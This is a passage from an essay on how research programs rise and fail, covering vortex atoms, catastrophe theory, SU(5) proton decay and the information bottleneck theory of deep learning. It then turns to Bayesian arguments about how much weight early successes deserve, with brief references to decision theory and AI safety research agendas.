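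In 1883 the Cambridge physicist J. J. Thomson applied the theory to chemistry. He calculated that up to six equal vortices could circle stably in a ring, but seven could not. He assumed that each vortex in an atom provided one chemical bond, so no atom in a gas should be able to bond with more than six others. This agreed with what chemists knew, since the most they had found was six chlorine atoms bonded to one tungsten atom. But the theory also wrongly gave nitrogen only one bond.

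The theory also made a wrong prediction about gases. In J. J. Thomson's version, a ring slows down when it gains energy, so the molecules of a hot gas move more slowly than those of a cold one. Osborne Reynolds objected that sound can't travel faster than the molecules that carry it. Sound should therefore slow down in a hot gas, but it speeds up.

Nobody could use the theory to explain gravity either. Tait had written in 1876 that physicists must reject it at once if someone showed that it couldn't explain gravity, but the mathematics was too difficult for anyone to show that. He thought a full analysis of two colliding rings might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. William Hicks, the program's most persistent mathematician, derived an attractive force from pulsating hollow rings, but his formula also implied a second kind of matter that would repel the ordinary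 kind.

Supporters of the vortex theory of atoms could always try another kind of vortex. In 1896 George FitzGerald calculated that if atoms were simple thin rings, a mercury atom would take up about 2,800 times as much space as a hydrogen atom, which experiments contradicted. He suggested thicker rings, or vortices shaped like spheres or worms. Kragh complains that the theory was so flexible that it could have explained a different atomic weight for chlorine too.

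Kelvin gave up on the vortex atom theory in about 1887. He had tried for years to prove that vortex rings were stable and had come to believe that they weren't, and he saw no way for the theory to explain magnetism or gravity. J. J. Thomson had moved on by 1890, although he said years later that he knew of nothing the theory was "manifestly incapable" of explaining. In 1898 Hicks published the last serious attempt to develop it. Kragh thinks that, by Lakatos's standards, the program had been declining almost from the start.

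Kragh calls this "abandonment by exhaustion" and stresses that no experiment clearly refuted the theory. That is fair to the program as a whole, but Reynolds had a good argument against the simplest version. And if Kelvin was right about stability, the theory had lost the permanence that first made it attractive.

The vortex atom theory's best-known legacy is in mathematics. Complicated spectra seemed to require complicated knots, and Tait wondered what had become of the simpler ones. He began to classify knots in 1876, and by 1884 his papers on them no longer mentioned atoms. Johann Listing had studied knots in 1847, but Tait's work made them a recognized branch of mathematics, which researchers now apply in fields from biophysics to quantum theory. J. J. Thomson also reused his stability calculations in 1904, in a model of the atom made of electrons.

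### Seven kinds of sudden change

Catastrophe theory started as pure mathematics. In the 1960s the French mathematician René Thom studied systems that settle at the lowest point of a curve, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. If a few outside factors slowly change the curve, the low point may vanish and the marble will suddenly roll somewhere else. Thom showed that with up to four factors, there are only seven typical ways for this to happen. People who used the theory mostly relied on the *cusp*, which has two factors, a and b:

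V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx

V is the height of the curve at x. The system can rest where the curve is flat, which is where x³ − ax − b = 0.

Christopher Zeeman of the University of Warwick, who gave the theory its name, applied the cusp to a dog that is both angry and afraid. In a simplified version, x runs from flight (negative) to attack (positive), b is how far the dog's rage exceeds its fear, and a is the combined strength of the two emotions. If a is 0 or less, each value of b has only one resting point, and the dog's behavior changes smoothly as b changes.

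If a is 3, there are two stable resting points whenever b is between −2 and 2. Suppose a frightened dog gradually gets angrier. It keeps backing away until b rises to 2. Its resting point, now at x = −1, then vanishes, x jumps to 2, and the dog attacks. If it then calms down, it doesn't retreat when b falls back below 2, but keeps attacking until b reaches −2. So the equation implies a sudden jump and a different threshold in each direction.

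The same equation from catastrophe theory seemed to fit heartbeats, stock market crashes, prison riots and the outbreak of war. By 1980 Zeeman was applying the theory to job satisfaction and the behavior of committees. Thom's theorem seemed to justify using it so widely, because if two factors control a system and it jumps, the jump typically takes the form of a cusp, even if nobody knows the mechanism.

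In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in *Nature*, arguing that people had greatly exaggerated what the theory could do for biology and social science. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) criticized a model of war by Zeeman and C. A. Isnard. In that model, support for military action depends on how serious a threat is and how much a war would cost. When both are high, opinion splits into hawks and doves, and a government may switch abruptly from one side to the other. Sussmann and Zahler objected that the catastrophes in such models only restate the fact that sudden changes occur.

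The dog example shows why this objection is serious. The model puts the thresholds at −2 and 2, but rage and fear have no units, so no experiment can check those numbers. Thom's theorem doesn't help, because it allows you to stretch and bend the axes to make the cusp fit. It also applies only near the point where the jumps begin, and it assumes that the system settles at a low point, which nobody had shown to be true of governments.

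Defenders replied that the critics had concentrated on weak examples. In optics, the theory correctly describes the bright curves that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool, and engineers can use it to study how ships capsize. The defenders also pointed out that qualitative predictions can be tested. An experimenter doesn't need to measure a dog's rage to check whether its thresholds differ. Statisticians later developed ways to fit cusps to data.

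These are good defenses of the mathematics, but not of most of the social models. In optics and shipbuilding, the curve V comes from known laws, and the theorem helps to analyze it. In his social models, Zeeman assumed a curve because the behavior looked like a cusp.

Most social scientists lost interest within a few years, and some economists later complained that their colleagues had overreacted. Obituaries of Thom, who died in 2002, reported that the theory's decline had depressed him in his later years. The mathematics is still sound, though much of it predates his program. Ecologists now use similar diagrams to study lakes that suddenly turn cloudy and clear slowly after pollution falls.

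### One symmetry for three forces

In 1974, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow at Harvard proposed a theory that, unlike Zeeman's model of dog aggression, made a numerical prediction that experimenters could test with a large enough tank of water.

Physicists describe three of the four known forces (the strong, the weak and the electromagnetic) with separate *symmetry groups*. A symmetry group is a set of changes that leave the equations the same, such as swapping one type of particle for another. Georgi and Glashow showed that all three groups fit inside one larger group, SU(5), which treats the electron, the neutrino and three varieties of the down antiquark as versions of the same thing.

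Physicists had long lacked a good explanation of why atoms are electrically neutral, and SU(5) provided one. It groups three down antiquarks with the electron and the neutrino, and the charges of these five particles must add up to zero. The electron's charge is −1 and the neutrino's is 0, so the three antiquarks must each have a charge of 1/3. The down quark's charge is therefore −1/3, and the up quark's is always one unit higher, at 2/3. A proton consists of two up quarks and a down quark, so its charge is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which balances the electron's.

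The theory also explained why the forces have different strengths. They would be equal at enormous energies and drift apart at lower ones. In May 1977 Michael Chanowitz, John Ellis and Mary K. Gaillard used the same reasoning to estimate the mass of the bottom quark, a month before physicists discovered it, and got it roughly right. (Their paper gave the answer as 2605, because somebody had misread a correction that said "2 to 5".)

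SU(5) predicted that matter would eventually fall apart. It requires new particles, about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ times heavier than a proton, that can turn quarks into electrons or their antiparticles, positrons. A proton could then decay into a positron and a short-lived particle called a pion. The proton's lifetime is proportional to the fourth power of the new particles' mass, so a threefold error in the mass changes the predicted lifetime by a factor of 81. *Uncertainties in the proton lifetime* (1980) estimated the lifetime at 8 × 10³⁰ years, give or take a factor of 100.

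The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, but experimenters can test for much longer proton lifetimes by watching many protons at once. A thousand tons of water contain about 3.3 × 10³² protons, so if the average lifetime were 10³¹ years, about 33 of them would decay each year. In August 1982 an American collaboration called IMB switched on a detector with 8,000 tons of water in a salt mine near Cleveland. After 130 days it had recorded no decays. By then the central estimate of the lifetime had fallen to about 2 × 10²⁹ years, so the detector should have recorded a great many.

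In 1983 IMB reported that the lifetime for this kind of decay must be more than about 6.5 × 10³¹ years. By the end of the decade IMB and a Japanese detector, Kamiokande, had raised the limit above 10³² years. The limit physicists now cite, 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, comes from a 2020 paper using data from Kamiokande's successor, Super-Kamiokande.

These experiments settled the question gradually. The 1983 limit ruled out the newer estimates but was well within the broad range from 1980, so a stubborn defender could have held out a little longer. The current limit is 30 times higher than the top of that range.

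The theory had other problems too. *Minimal SU(5) theory on the edge* (2024) describes the theory's simplest form as predictive enough for experiments to rule it out, partly because it gives electron-like particles and their partner quarks equal masses at very high energies. This implies that the strange quark should be about 200 times as heavy as the down quark, but the actual ratio is about 20. Around 1990, precise measurements at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also showed that the strengths of the three forces don't quite meet.

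Larger versions of the theory remain possible. *Minimal SU(5) theory on the edge* examines two that add just enough to give neutrinos a mass. Another group, SO(10), puts all the matter particles of one family, plus an extra neutrino, into a single set of sixteen. Supersymmetric versions give every known particle a heavier partner, which helps the forces' strengths meet. The simplest supersymmetric version conflicts with searches for another kind of proton decay, but more complicated ones don't. Many of these larger theories allow a proton lifetime of 10³⁵ years or more. They are harder to refute than minimal SU(5) because they have more quantities to adjust.

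The detectors built to look for nucleon decay turned out to be useful for studying neutrinos. IMB and Kamiokande recorded neutrinos from an exploding star in 1987, and Super-Kamiokande showed in 1998 that neutrinos have mass.

### Learning by forgetting

Machine learning has a more recent example. A neural network often has enough adjustable numbers to memorize all its training examples, yet it usually does well on new ones. Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thought this was because networks learn to discard irrelevant details of their inputs.

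The idea came from the *information bottleneck*, a principle that Tishby and two collaborators had proposed in 1999. Suppose you want a summary T of some data X that will help you predict Y. The best summary minimizes

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits you learn about one thing from another, and β sets how much you value prediction over brevity. If the goal is to recognize cats, a good summary of a photograph would keep the ears and leave out the wallpaper.

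Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this on small networks. Identifying one of the 4,096 equally likely inputs took 12 bits, but the correct answer was a yes or no, which took only 1. An ideal layer could discard about 11 of the 12 bits. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the answer. For thousands of passes after that, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these phases fitting and compression, and believed that compression was largely responsible for networks' success on new data.

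They attributed compression to randomness in training. Training usually adjusts a network after each small random batch of examples. Once the network makes few mistakes, the adjustments are mostly random, and they argued that this randomness removes any detail the answer doesn't depend on.

The same account explained why many layers help. A network with one hidden layer did poorly even after 10,000 passes, but one with six had all the relevant information at its output within 400. If the time needed grows exponentially with the amount of compression, six small steps are much faster than one large one. For example, compressing by six units at once would take time proportional to e⁶, about 403, while six steps of one unit each would take six times e, about 16.

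A video of one of Tishby's talks spread quickly among AI researchers, and Quanta Magazine's *New theory cracks open the black box of deep learning* (2017) presented the theory as a possible explanation of how deep learning works. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, however, asked whether their findings would hold for larger networks and real problems, and said that the theory could explain deep learning's success if they did.

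Within months, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues published a critique, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018). They reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. Then they changed the *activation function*, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. The original was tanh, which squeezes every output into the range from −1 to 1. The replacement was ReLU, a more popular function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, but the networks still did well on new data.

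The explanation lay in how both teams measured information. They sorted each neuron's outputs into bins, using 30 for tanh. Early in training, the outputs are spread over many bins, and 30 equally full bins could carry about 4.9 bits. As training makes the network's weights larger, tanh pushes nearly all the outputs towards −1 or 1, so they land in the two end bins, which carry about 1 bit. The measured information therefore falls, even though the bins aren't part of the network and a tanh neuron's exact output still determines its input.

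Saxe and colleagues tested the theory's other claims separately. When they trained tanh networks on only 30% of the data, the networks compressed but did worse on new examples. Some simple linear networks did well without compressing. The critics also trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness, and tanh networks compressed just as before.

One experiment partly supported Tishby's intuition. The critics gave a network 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, and its information about the useless ones did fall. But this happened while the network was learning the useful ones, not in a later phase, and its total information about the input rose.

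Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied during the paper's public review. They said that the critics had estimated the information badly and that ReLU networks do compress if you measure them properly. In a later manuscript with Amichai Painsky, they argued for a direct link between compression and accuracy on new data. Shwartz-Ziv's *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) still listed the manuscript as unpublished a year after Tishby's death.

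Later experiments partly supported each side. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress when some of the input is irrelevant to the task. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that another group saw compression consistently only in the output layer, and that a review by Bernhard Geiger concluded compression was more likely to be absent. *To Compress or Not to Compress*, a 2023 review co-written by Shwartz-Ziv, calls the results inconsistent.

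The reply was therefore partly right, since ReLU doesn't always prevent compression. But if the compression phase appears only for some tasks and some methods of measurement, it can't be the general explanation it was proposed to be.

Researchers are still working on the idea. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) accepts that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to succeed, but says the theory continues to inspire research. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) attributes late compression to the network gradually clustering examples that have the same answer. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the two-phase idea to training language models.

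*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) is the most direct attempt at repair. It redefines the bottleneck and reports clear compression phases in many cases where the original version shows none. But one could choose a definition just to make the phase appear, so the result would be more convincing if the new measure also predicted which networks will do well on new data.

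Other researchers have used the principle to design training methods. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that rewards compression. This use doesn't depend on whether ordinary networks compress by themselves. Saxe and colleagues suggested it in 2018 and pointed out that they were criticizing one theory about deep learning, not the bottleneck principle itself.

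### Did precise predictions end the programs sooner?

These four programs only partly fit the expectation that programs that make precise predictions fail faster than vague ones.

| Program | Clearest prediction | Time until serious trouble | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex atoms | Sound slows down in a hot gas | 16 years (1867–1883) | Kelvin left in about 1887, Hicks after 1898 |
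| Catastrophe theory in social science | Behavior jumps, with a different threshold each way | About 5 years (1972–1977) | Most users left within a few years |
| Minimal SU(5) | Protons last about 10³¹ years, within a factor of 100 | 9 years (1974–1983) | Physicists moved to larger versions |
| Information bottleneck | Deep networks compress after they fit | About 8 months (2017) | Researchers still disagree |

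The dates for catastrophe theory run from Thom's 1972 book to the article in *Nature*. Its critics complained mainly that it was vague, though it should have lasted longest if vagueness protected a program. Vortex atoms fit that idea better, because the theory's supporters could nearly always blame a failure on the difficulty of the mathematics or on the wrong choice of vortex, and some did so for thirty years.

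How quickly a program unravels seems to depend as much on how hard its predictions are to test as on how precise they are. Minimal SU(5) lasted nine years mainly because testing it required building an underground detector filled with purified water. That detector, IMB, produced its first results within months of starting up. The information bottleneck account made no comparable numerical prediction, but anyone with a computer could test it by downloading the code and changing the activation function.

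Precision may affect how a program ends more than when it ends. Physicists can say what was wrong with minimal SU(5), whereas J. J. Thomson still called the vortex atom a goal to aim at after he had stopped working on it. But the proton experiments ruled out only the precise version, and the broader hope of uniting the forces survived in theories that predict less.

Four cases can't establish a rule. They come from different fields and centuries, and their end dates are debatable. The vortex atom program lasted 20 years if you stop with Kelvin and 31 if you stop with Hicks. All four were also hand-picked from programs that ran into trouble.

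## How much should an early run of successes count?

The vortex atom theory was wrong, but in its first two decades it seemed to explain why atoms last, why they give off light of particular colors and how many bonds they can form. A generation earlier, the Cambridge polymath William Whewell had argued in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840) that a theory with such varied successes is almost certainly true.

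Whewell held that a theory gets some credit for explaining known facts and more for predicting further facts of the same kind. He thought the best evidence was *consilience*, in which a theory devised for one class of facts also explains a quite different class. Newton worked out his law of gravitation from the motions of the planets and the Moon. It then explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow wobble of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated to those motions. "No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence", Whewell wrote, and he knew of no case where consilience had favored a theory that later proved false.

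William Whewell argued that a theory that explains very different kinds of facts must be true. His two favorite examples, Newton's law of gravitation and the wave theory of light, have since become counterexamples. Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's law, and physicists abandoned the ether that light waves were supposed to travel through. People still use the equations of both theories, so a weaker version of Whewell's claim survives. A theory that explains very different things is probably right about something, though it may take a century to find out what.

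Whewell also suggested watching how a theory changes as it spreads to new subjects. A true theory gets simpler because the parts it already has are enough, while a false one needs a new part each time. People who thought light was a stream of particles had to give the particles "fits" to explain the colors of thin films, "sides" to explain polarization, and special forces to explain crystals. The parts of such a theory, he wrote, "hold together only while he presses them". The vortex atom does badly on this test because its supporters kept needing new kinds of vortex. But the test takes years, and people usually have to decide whether to join a research program long before then.

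### When one fact tells you about another

In *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), the philosopher Wayne Myrvold restated the argument in terms of probability. A Bayesian represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. For Myrvold, a hypothesis unifies two facts if learning one tells you more about the other when you assume the hypothesis is true than when you don't.

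One of Myrvold's examples is the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus. Planets usually drift in one direction against the stars, but occasionally each one turns back for a while. Ptolemy put the Earth at the center and gave each planet an extra small circle, called an epicycle, to produce these reversals. In Copernicus's system, Jupiter only seems to turn back, because the Earth is overtaking it. Jupiter takes 11.86 years to go around the Sun and the Earth takes one, so each year the Earth gains 1 − 1/11.86 = 0.916 of a lap on Jupiter and overtakes it every 1/0.916 = 1.09 years, or about 399 days. Ptolemy had to get that interval from separate observations, because his geometry allowed the epicycle to turn at any speed.

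The historian Thomas Kuhn rejected the common claim that Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's. He argued that both used over thirty circles and were about equally accurate, so the initial choice between them could only be a matter of taste. Myrvold offers a better reason for choosing Copernicus. The same observations supported Copernicus's system more strongly, because his system made the observations informative about one another.

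In a later paper, *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, Myrvold (2016) isolates this effect with coins. Two reports of ten tosses both read HHHTTHTHHT. They may describe the same ten tosses of one fair coin, or each may describe a different fair coin. Either way, the first report had a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing that sequence. The second was certain to match it if there was one coin, but had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching if there were two. The match therefore multiplies the odds in favor of one coin by 1,024.

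The general rule, for a hypothesis h and two pieces of evidence, is

W(h; e₁ and e₂) = W(h; e₁) + W(h; e₂) + U

W measures how strongly evidence supports h. It is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if h is true divided by its probability if h is false. U measures the extra support from unification. It is based on a second ratio, the probability of both facts together divided by the product of their separate probabilities. U is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio if h is true minus its logarithm if h is false. In the coin example, neither report favors either hypothesis by itself, so both W terms on the right are 0. U is 10 − 0 = 10, so the likelihood ratio for the two reports together is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

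Myrvold disagrees with some philosophers who think a theory deserves further credit for tracing several facts to a common cause, and adapts an example from the philosopher Marc Lange to show why. A patient has two symptoms. One disease causes both, and two other diseases cause one each, equally reliably. The symptoms support both explanations to the same degree, so the choice depends on how common the diseases are. If each affects one person in 1,000 and they occur independently, the single disease is the better guess, because only one person in a million has both of the others. But if the single disease affects one person in a million and the others affect one in 100 each, a hundred times as many people have the pair as have the single disease.

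A common explanation can still be a reason to work on a theory, because the theory would be so valuable if true. But Myrvold warns that a common explanation doesn't make the theory any more likely to be true.

### Ten successes, or one success ten times

Suppose a new framework has a 1% chance of being right. If it is right, it will solve any given problem in its field with probability 0.9. If it is wrong, it will still appear to solve half of them. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Ten independent successes in a row multiply the initial odds of 1 to 99 by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, which gives odds of 357 to 99, a probability of about 78%.

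Now suppose the ten problems are versions of one problem, so that any framework that solves one solves them all. The likelihood ratio for the whole set is then only 1.8, which raises the odds to 1.8 to 99, a probability of about 1.8%. An enthusiast could present the same list of ten solved problems in either case.

Myrvold's rule, extended to ten facts, gives the same answer. On its own, each success contributes log₂ 1.8 = 0.85, so ten contribute 8.5. But a wrong framework that solved the first problem would have solved the other nine too, so the successes are highly informative about one another even if the framework is wrong. U is therefore about −7.6, which brings the total back to 0.85, so the framework's apparent breadth adds no support beyond that of a single success.

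The result is also sensitive to the other assumptions:

| Record | Chance that a wrong framework solves a given problem | Probability that the framework is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent problems, all solved | 50% | 78% |
| Ten independent problems, nine solved | 50% | 29% |
| Ten problems that amount to three, all solved | 50% | 5.6% |
| One problem in ten guises, solved | 50% | 1.8% |
| Ten independent problems, all solved | 80% | 3.2% |

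Most real records fall between the extremes. UDT straightforwardly answered only two of the ten problems on Wei Dai's list. Both answers came from noticing that one computation determines two events, so the record is closer to one success than to ten.

Atomism had a much better record. As Myrvold recounts, Jean Perrin listed 13 phenomena that, if atoms exist, all measure Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. If matter were continuous, there would be no reason for the 13 results to agree. If each of the other 12 had a 1 in 10 chance of landing near the first by accident, all 12 would do so only once in a trillion times. The sceptics who changed their minds about atoms had good reason to.

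### How easily could a wrong framework have done it?

In the last row of the table, the problems are independent and the framework solves them all, but the probability reaches only 3.2% because a wrong framework would usually have solved them too. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid similarly argue in *Unification and Surprise* that finding a unified theory doesn't suggest that the truth is unified unless there was good reason to doubt that anyone could build one.

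In their numerical example, the probability that the true theory of some subject is unified starts at 2/11, or about 18%. Somebody then finds a unified theory that fits the data. If people could have built one whether or not the truth was unified, the discovery is no evidence and the probability stays at 18%. But suppose that when the truth isn't unified, the data allow a unified theory only one time in ten. The probability then rises to

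(2/11) / (2/11 + 0.1 × 9/11) ≈ 69%

There may also be a second unified theory that nobody has found, so the probability that this one is right is a little lower, about 66%.

Conspiracy theories fail this test. Believers are impressed that one plot explains so many events, but a storyteller can always add another conspirator, so there was never much doubt that some plot would fit. Scholars can run into the same problem. Some linked the spread of the Indo-European languages to the spread of farming from Anatolia, while others linked it to horse riders from the Eurasian steppe. Both accounts were popular, and each tied the languages to another great change in prehistory. But the evidence was loose enough that a careful scholar could expect to make some unified story fit. Recent genetic studies suggest that the history was more complicated.

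Grand unified theories in physics had an early success that really was surprising. Castellani and colleagues put the chance that the known particles would fit neatly into a unified symmetry group at around 3% if there were no grand unified theory. If such a theory had a 3% chance of being true beforehand, the fit raises this to 49%. Proton decay experiments still ruled out minimal SU(5). The fit is evidence for grand unification in general, including theories based on several other groups.

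Castellani and colleagues seem to disagree with Myrvold less than they suggest. They present their argument as a correction to his account, which had left no room for this kind of support. But they count the discovery of a unified theory as evidence in its own right, then ask Myrvold's question of how probable that evidence would be if the theory were false.

A framework with an undefined term can be adjusted to fit known answers, just as a conspiracy theory can be adjusted by adding another conspirator. So the commenter who thought it was cheating to choose UDT's undefined M to fit the accepted answer had a sound point about evidence.

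### Old puzzles and new ones

Dai knew the puzzles on his list before he proposed UDT. Philosophers say that a theory *accommodates* a fact if somebody designed it to fit that fact, and *predicts* the fact if it fits without being designed to, even if the fact was already known. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the example of a slow shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the shift long before general relativity, but many people still count it as a prediction because Einstein apparently didn't use it to build the theory.

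Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting new data than for fitting data already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that John Stuart Mill, arguing against Whewell, thought successful predictions served to impress "the ignorant vulgar". The economist John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason justifies the extra confidence.

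The opposite extreme is the view that a theory gets no support from the facts it was built to fit. Colin Howson refuted this with the example of an urn of black and white tickets. If you draw 1,000 tickets, replacing each one, and 600 are black, you conclude that about 60% of the tickets in the urn are black. You built that hypothesis from the data, and the data support it very well.

Patrick Maher's example shows why successful predictions are persuasive. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both now predict heads, but most people would trust the second person far more. The chance of guessing 99 fair tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a method that works.

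Many philosophers therefore take a middle view, which Dellsén describes as widely accepted, that prediction is better than accommodation only because it is a sign of some other merit. For Maher, that merit is a reliable method. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a fault only when researchers don't guard against *overfitting*, which means fitting the accidents in the data as well as the pattern.

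A formula with enough adjustable terms can fit any set of data points. Fitelson and Sharber, in *Some Remarks on the Model Selection Problem*, point out that for any n data points, some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through them all. Suppose a seedling is 1.1, 1.9, 3.2 and 3.8 centimeters tall after one, two, three and four weeks. The best-fitting straight line misses every point slightly and predicts a height of about 5.8 centimeters in week six, while the cubic curve that passes through all four points predicts −1.9 centimeters.

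In conceptual work, exceptions and special definitions work like the extra terms. A theory of choice with a special rule for each known puzzle would solve all of them and be useless for the next one. UDT was never that bad, since its central rule is short. But its first fresh test came from cases people thought of afterwards, including the five-and-ten problem and commitment races, and it did much worse on those than on the old ones.

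Even this comparison isn't quite fair to UDT. Forum users are more likely to write up a new case if the theory gets it wrong, so the new cases were probably harder than average. Vanessa Kosoy's view that later work had supported UDT's recommendations in many scenarios also suggests that some successes attracted less notice.

Accommodation has one advantage of its own, Dellsén points out, because nobody can have faked data to support a hypothesis that didn't exist yet. Old puzzles have a similar advantage. Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem forty years before UDT, so he can't have designed it to suit the theory, whereas a supporter who invents a new puzzle may, without any dishonesty, pick one that does. New cases are therefore most convincing when they come from people who don't care whether the framework succeeds.

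### The best of twenty

The calculations so far assume that you chose a framework before looking at its record. In practice, you often hear about a framework because its record is good.

Imagine 20 worthless frameworks, each with an even chance of appearing to solve any of ten puzzles. There are 1,024 possible records for each framework, and 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of them include at least eight successes. Any particular framework therefore has a 5.5% chance of doing that well. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

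1 − (1 − 56/1,024)²⁰ ≈ 67.5%

In a field that has produced nothing of value, there is about a two in three chance that at least one framework solves eight or more of the ten best-known puzzles. Given ten new puzzles, that framework would solve five on average.

If one of the 20 frameworks is right and solves each puzzle with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one framework solves eight or more rises from 67.5% to about 98%. Hearing that some framework has done this well is therefore only weak evidence that the field contains a right one, with a likelihood ratio of 98/67.5, or about 1.4. If you had picked a single framework in advance and it had done this well, the ratio in its favor would be 93/5.5, or about 17.

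To correct for selection, you need to know how many frameworks people tried, which is usually hard to find out. Researchers rarely publish an idea that failed on its second puzzle, and a person who tries a dozen ideas in private may remember only the one that worked. Even a complete count can overstate the effect of selection, because twenty versions of the same idea give fewer chances of a lucky run of successes than twenty unrelated ideas.

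### How often early promise lasts

Researchers in medicine and psychology have measured how often promising results hold up. In 2003 Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed up 101 papers from leading basic science journals, published between 1979 and 1983, in which researchers had explicitly promised a new treatment or way to prevent disease. By October 2002, researchers had published randomized trials of 27 of these ideas, and 19 of the 27 had done well in at least one trial. Regulators had licensed five for clinical use, and doctors were using only one of them widely.

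This study started with the promises and then looked for their outcomes, so it avoids collecting only failures. It still somewhat understates the eventual success rate, because some ideas take more than twenty years to reach patients.

An example from genetics is closer to a whole research program. For years psychiatrists studied a few genes that seemed likely, on biological grounds, to affect the risk of depression, and many small studies reported links. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied genes in several large samples, the biggest with more than 440,000 people. They found no clear support for any of the proposed links, and as a group the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

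The earlier successes involved different problems, but the studies behind them shared weaknesses. The samples were too small to detect the tiny effects that single genes usually have, researchers could try several versions of an analysis, and journals preferred positive results. Under these conditions a wrong hypothesis will keep producing successes, so a long list of them is weak evidence.

Large replication projects have measured how often published results hold up. In 2015 a team of psychologists repeated 100 published studies. Nearly all of the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which repeated common types of laboratory experiment in biomedicine, reported in 2025 that between 15% and 45% of the results held up, depending on the criterion. In 2026 the SCORE project, which covered the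 social and behavioral sciences, reported replicating the findings of about half of 164 papers.

None of these figures measures the chance that a promising framework in decision theory or AI alignment will last. A replication checks whether the same procedure gives the same result again. UDT's answer to Newcomb's problem always passes that check, since anyone who repeats the calculation concludes that you should take one box. But it was unclear whether the theory would work on other problems.

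The medical study is a closer comparison, because it measured whether early promise led to something useful. But drugs have to pass an agreed test, the randomized trial, and theories of rational choice have no equivalent. The dispute over the bomb showed that people can't even agree on which of FDT's recommendations count as successes. Drugs also fail for different reasons. A drug may work in mice but poison people, or the company developing it may run out of money, and neither has much to do with whether someone can define a logical counterfactual.

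Still, these studies are useful because they show that experts often overestimated what early results would lead to, even in fields with better tests than conceptual research has. They give no reason to expect conceptual researchers to judge their own ideas better.

A more relevant rate might come from recent surveys of AI safety research. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), for example, describes work that uses simple tools on specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. The entry names some of the people involved, explains how the work is meant to help, lists publications and gives an estimate of 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers.

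Comparing surveys from successive years would show which agendas grew, shrank or disappeared. The surveyors wrote each list before anyone knew how the work would turn out, so the comparison would include agendas that everybody later forgot. It would also show whether researchers kept an agenda's original purpose or replaced it when it looked unattainable.

A count of research agendas could not show which ones succeeded. An agenda might disappear because someone solved the problem, because its funding ended or because its members started calling it something else. Several researchers from the DeepMind team that cut back its work on sparse autoencoders co-wrote a paper listed under pragmatic interpretability. Their move might be counted as one program ending and another starting, though they may be using much of the same knowledge. A few years is also too short a period to judge by, since the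 vortex atom would have looked healthy in any annual survey of the 1870s.

To calculate a success rate from the surveys, someone would have to write down what each agenda promised, choose a date, and have people outside the agenda judge the results. Nobody can fairly judge whether a promise as vague as "progress on understanding agency" was kept.

### What to write down at the start

A researcher with a new framework can't know its true likelihood ratio, but can find out early whether the evidence is weaker than it looks. One way is to count how many of the solved problems are independent. If a wrong framework that solved one problem would probably have solved another as well, the two should count as little more than one. It helps to have a critic group the problems, since the person who noticed that ten problems have something in common will naturally want to count all ten.

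The researcher should also list the terms the framework uses but doesn't define, and note which solutions depend on them. For UDT, that list would have begun with M and the utility function. A simple check is to have several people who haven't seen the accepted answer to a problem apply the framework to it separately. If their answers differ, the framework has not solved that problem, and the original solution probably relied on its author's judgment about what the answer should be.

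Finally, the researcher should describe a case that the framework wasn't built for and state publicly in advance, with a date, which result would count against it. *State of the field* (2013) discusses a scientist who already has the data and pretends to have predicted them, which most people feel is a kind of fraud. A researcher who remembers successes better than failures can do the same thing by accident.

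The new case should be hard enough that a simpler method might fail on it, and researchers should try the simpler method too. DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar harmful requests met most of these conditions, and the team learned more from it than they would have from another dictionary of readable features.

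## When should a program in trouble be dropped?

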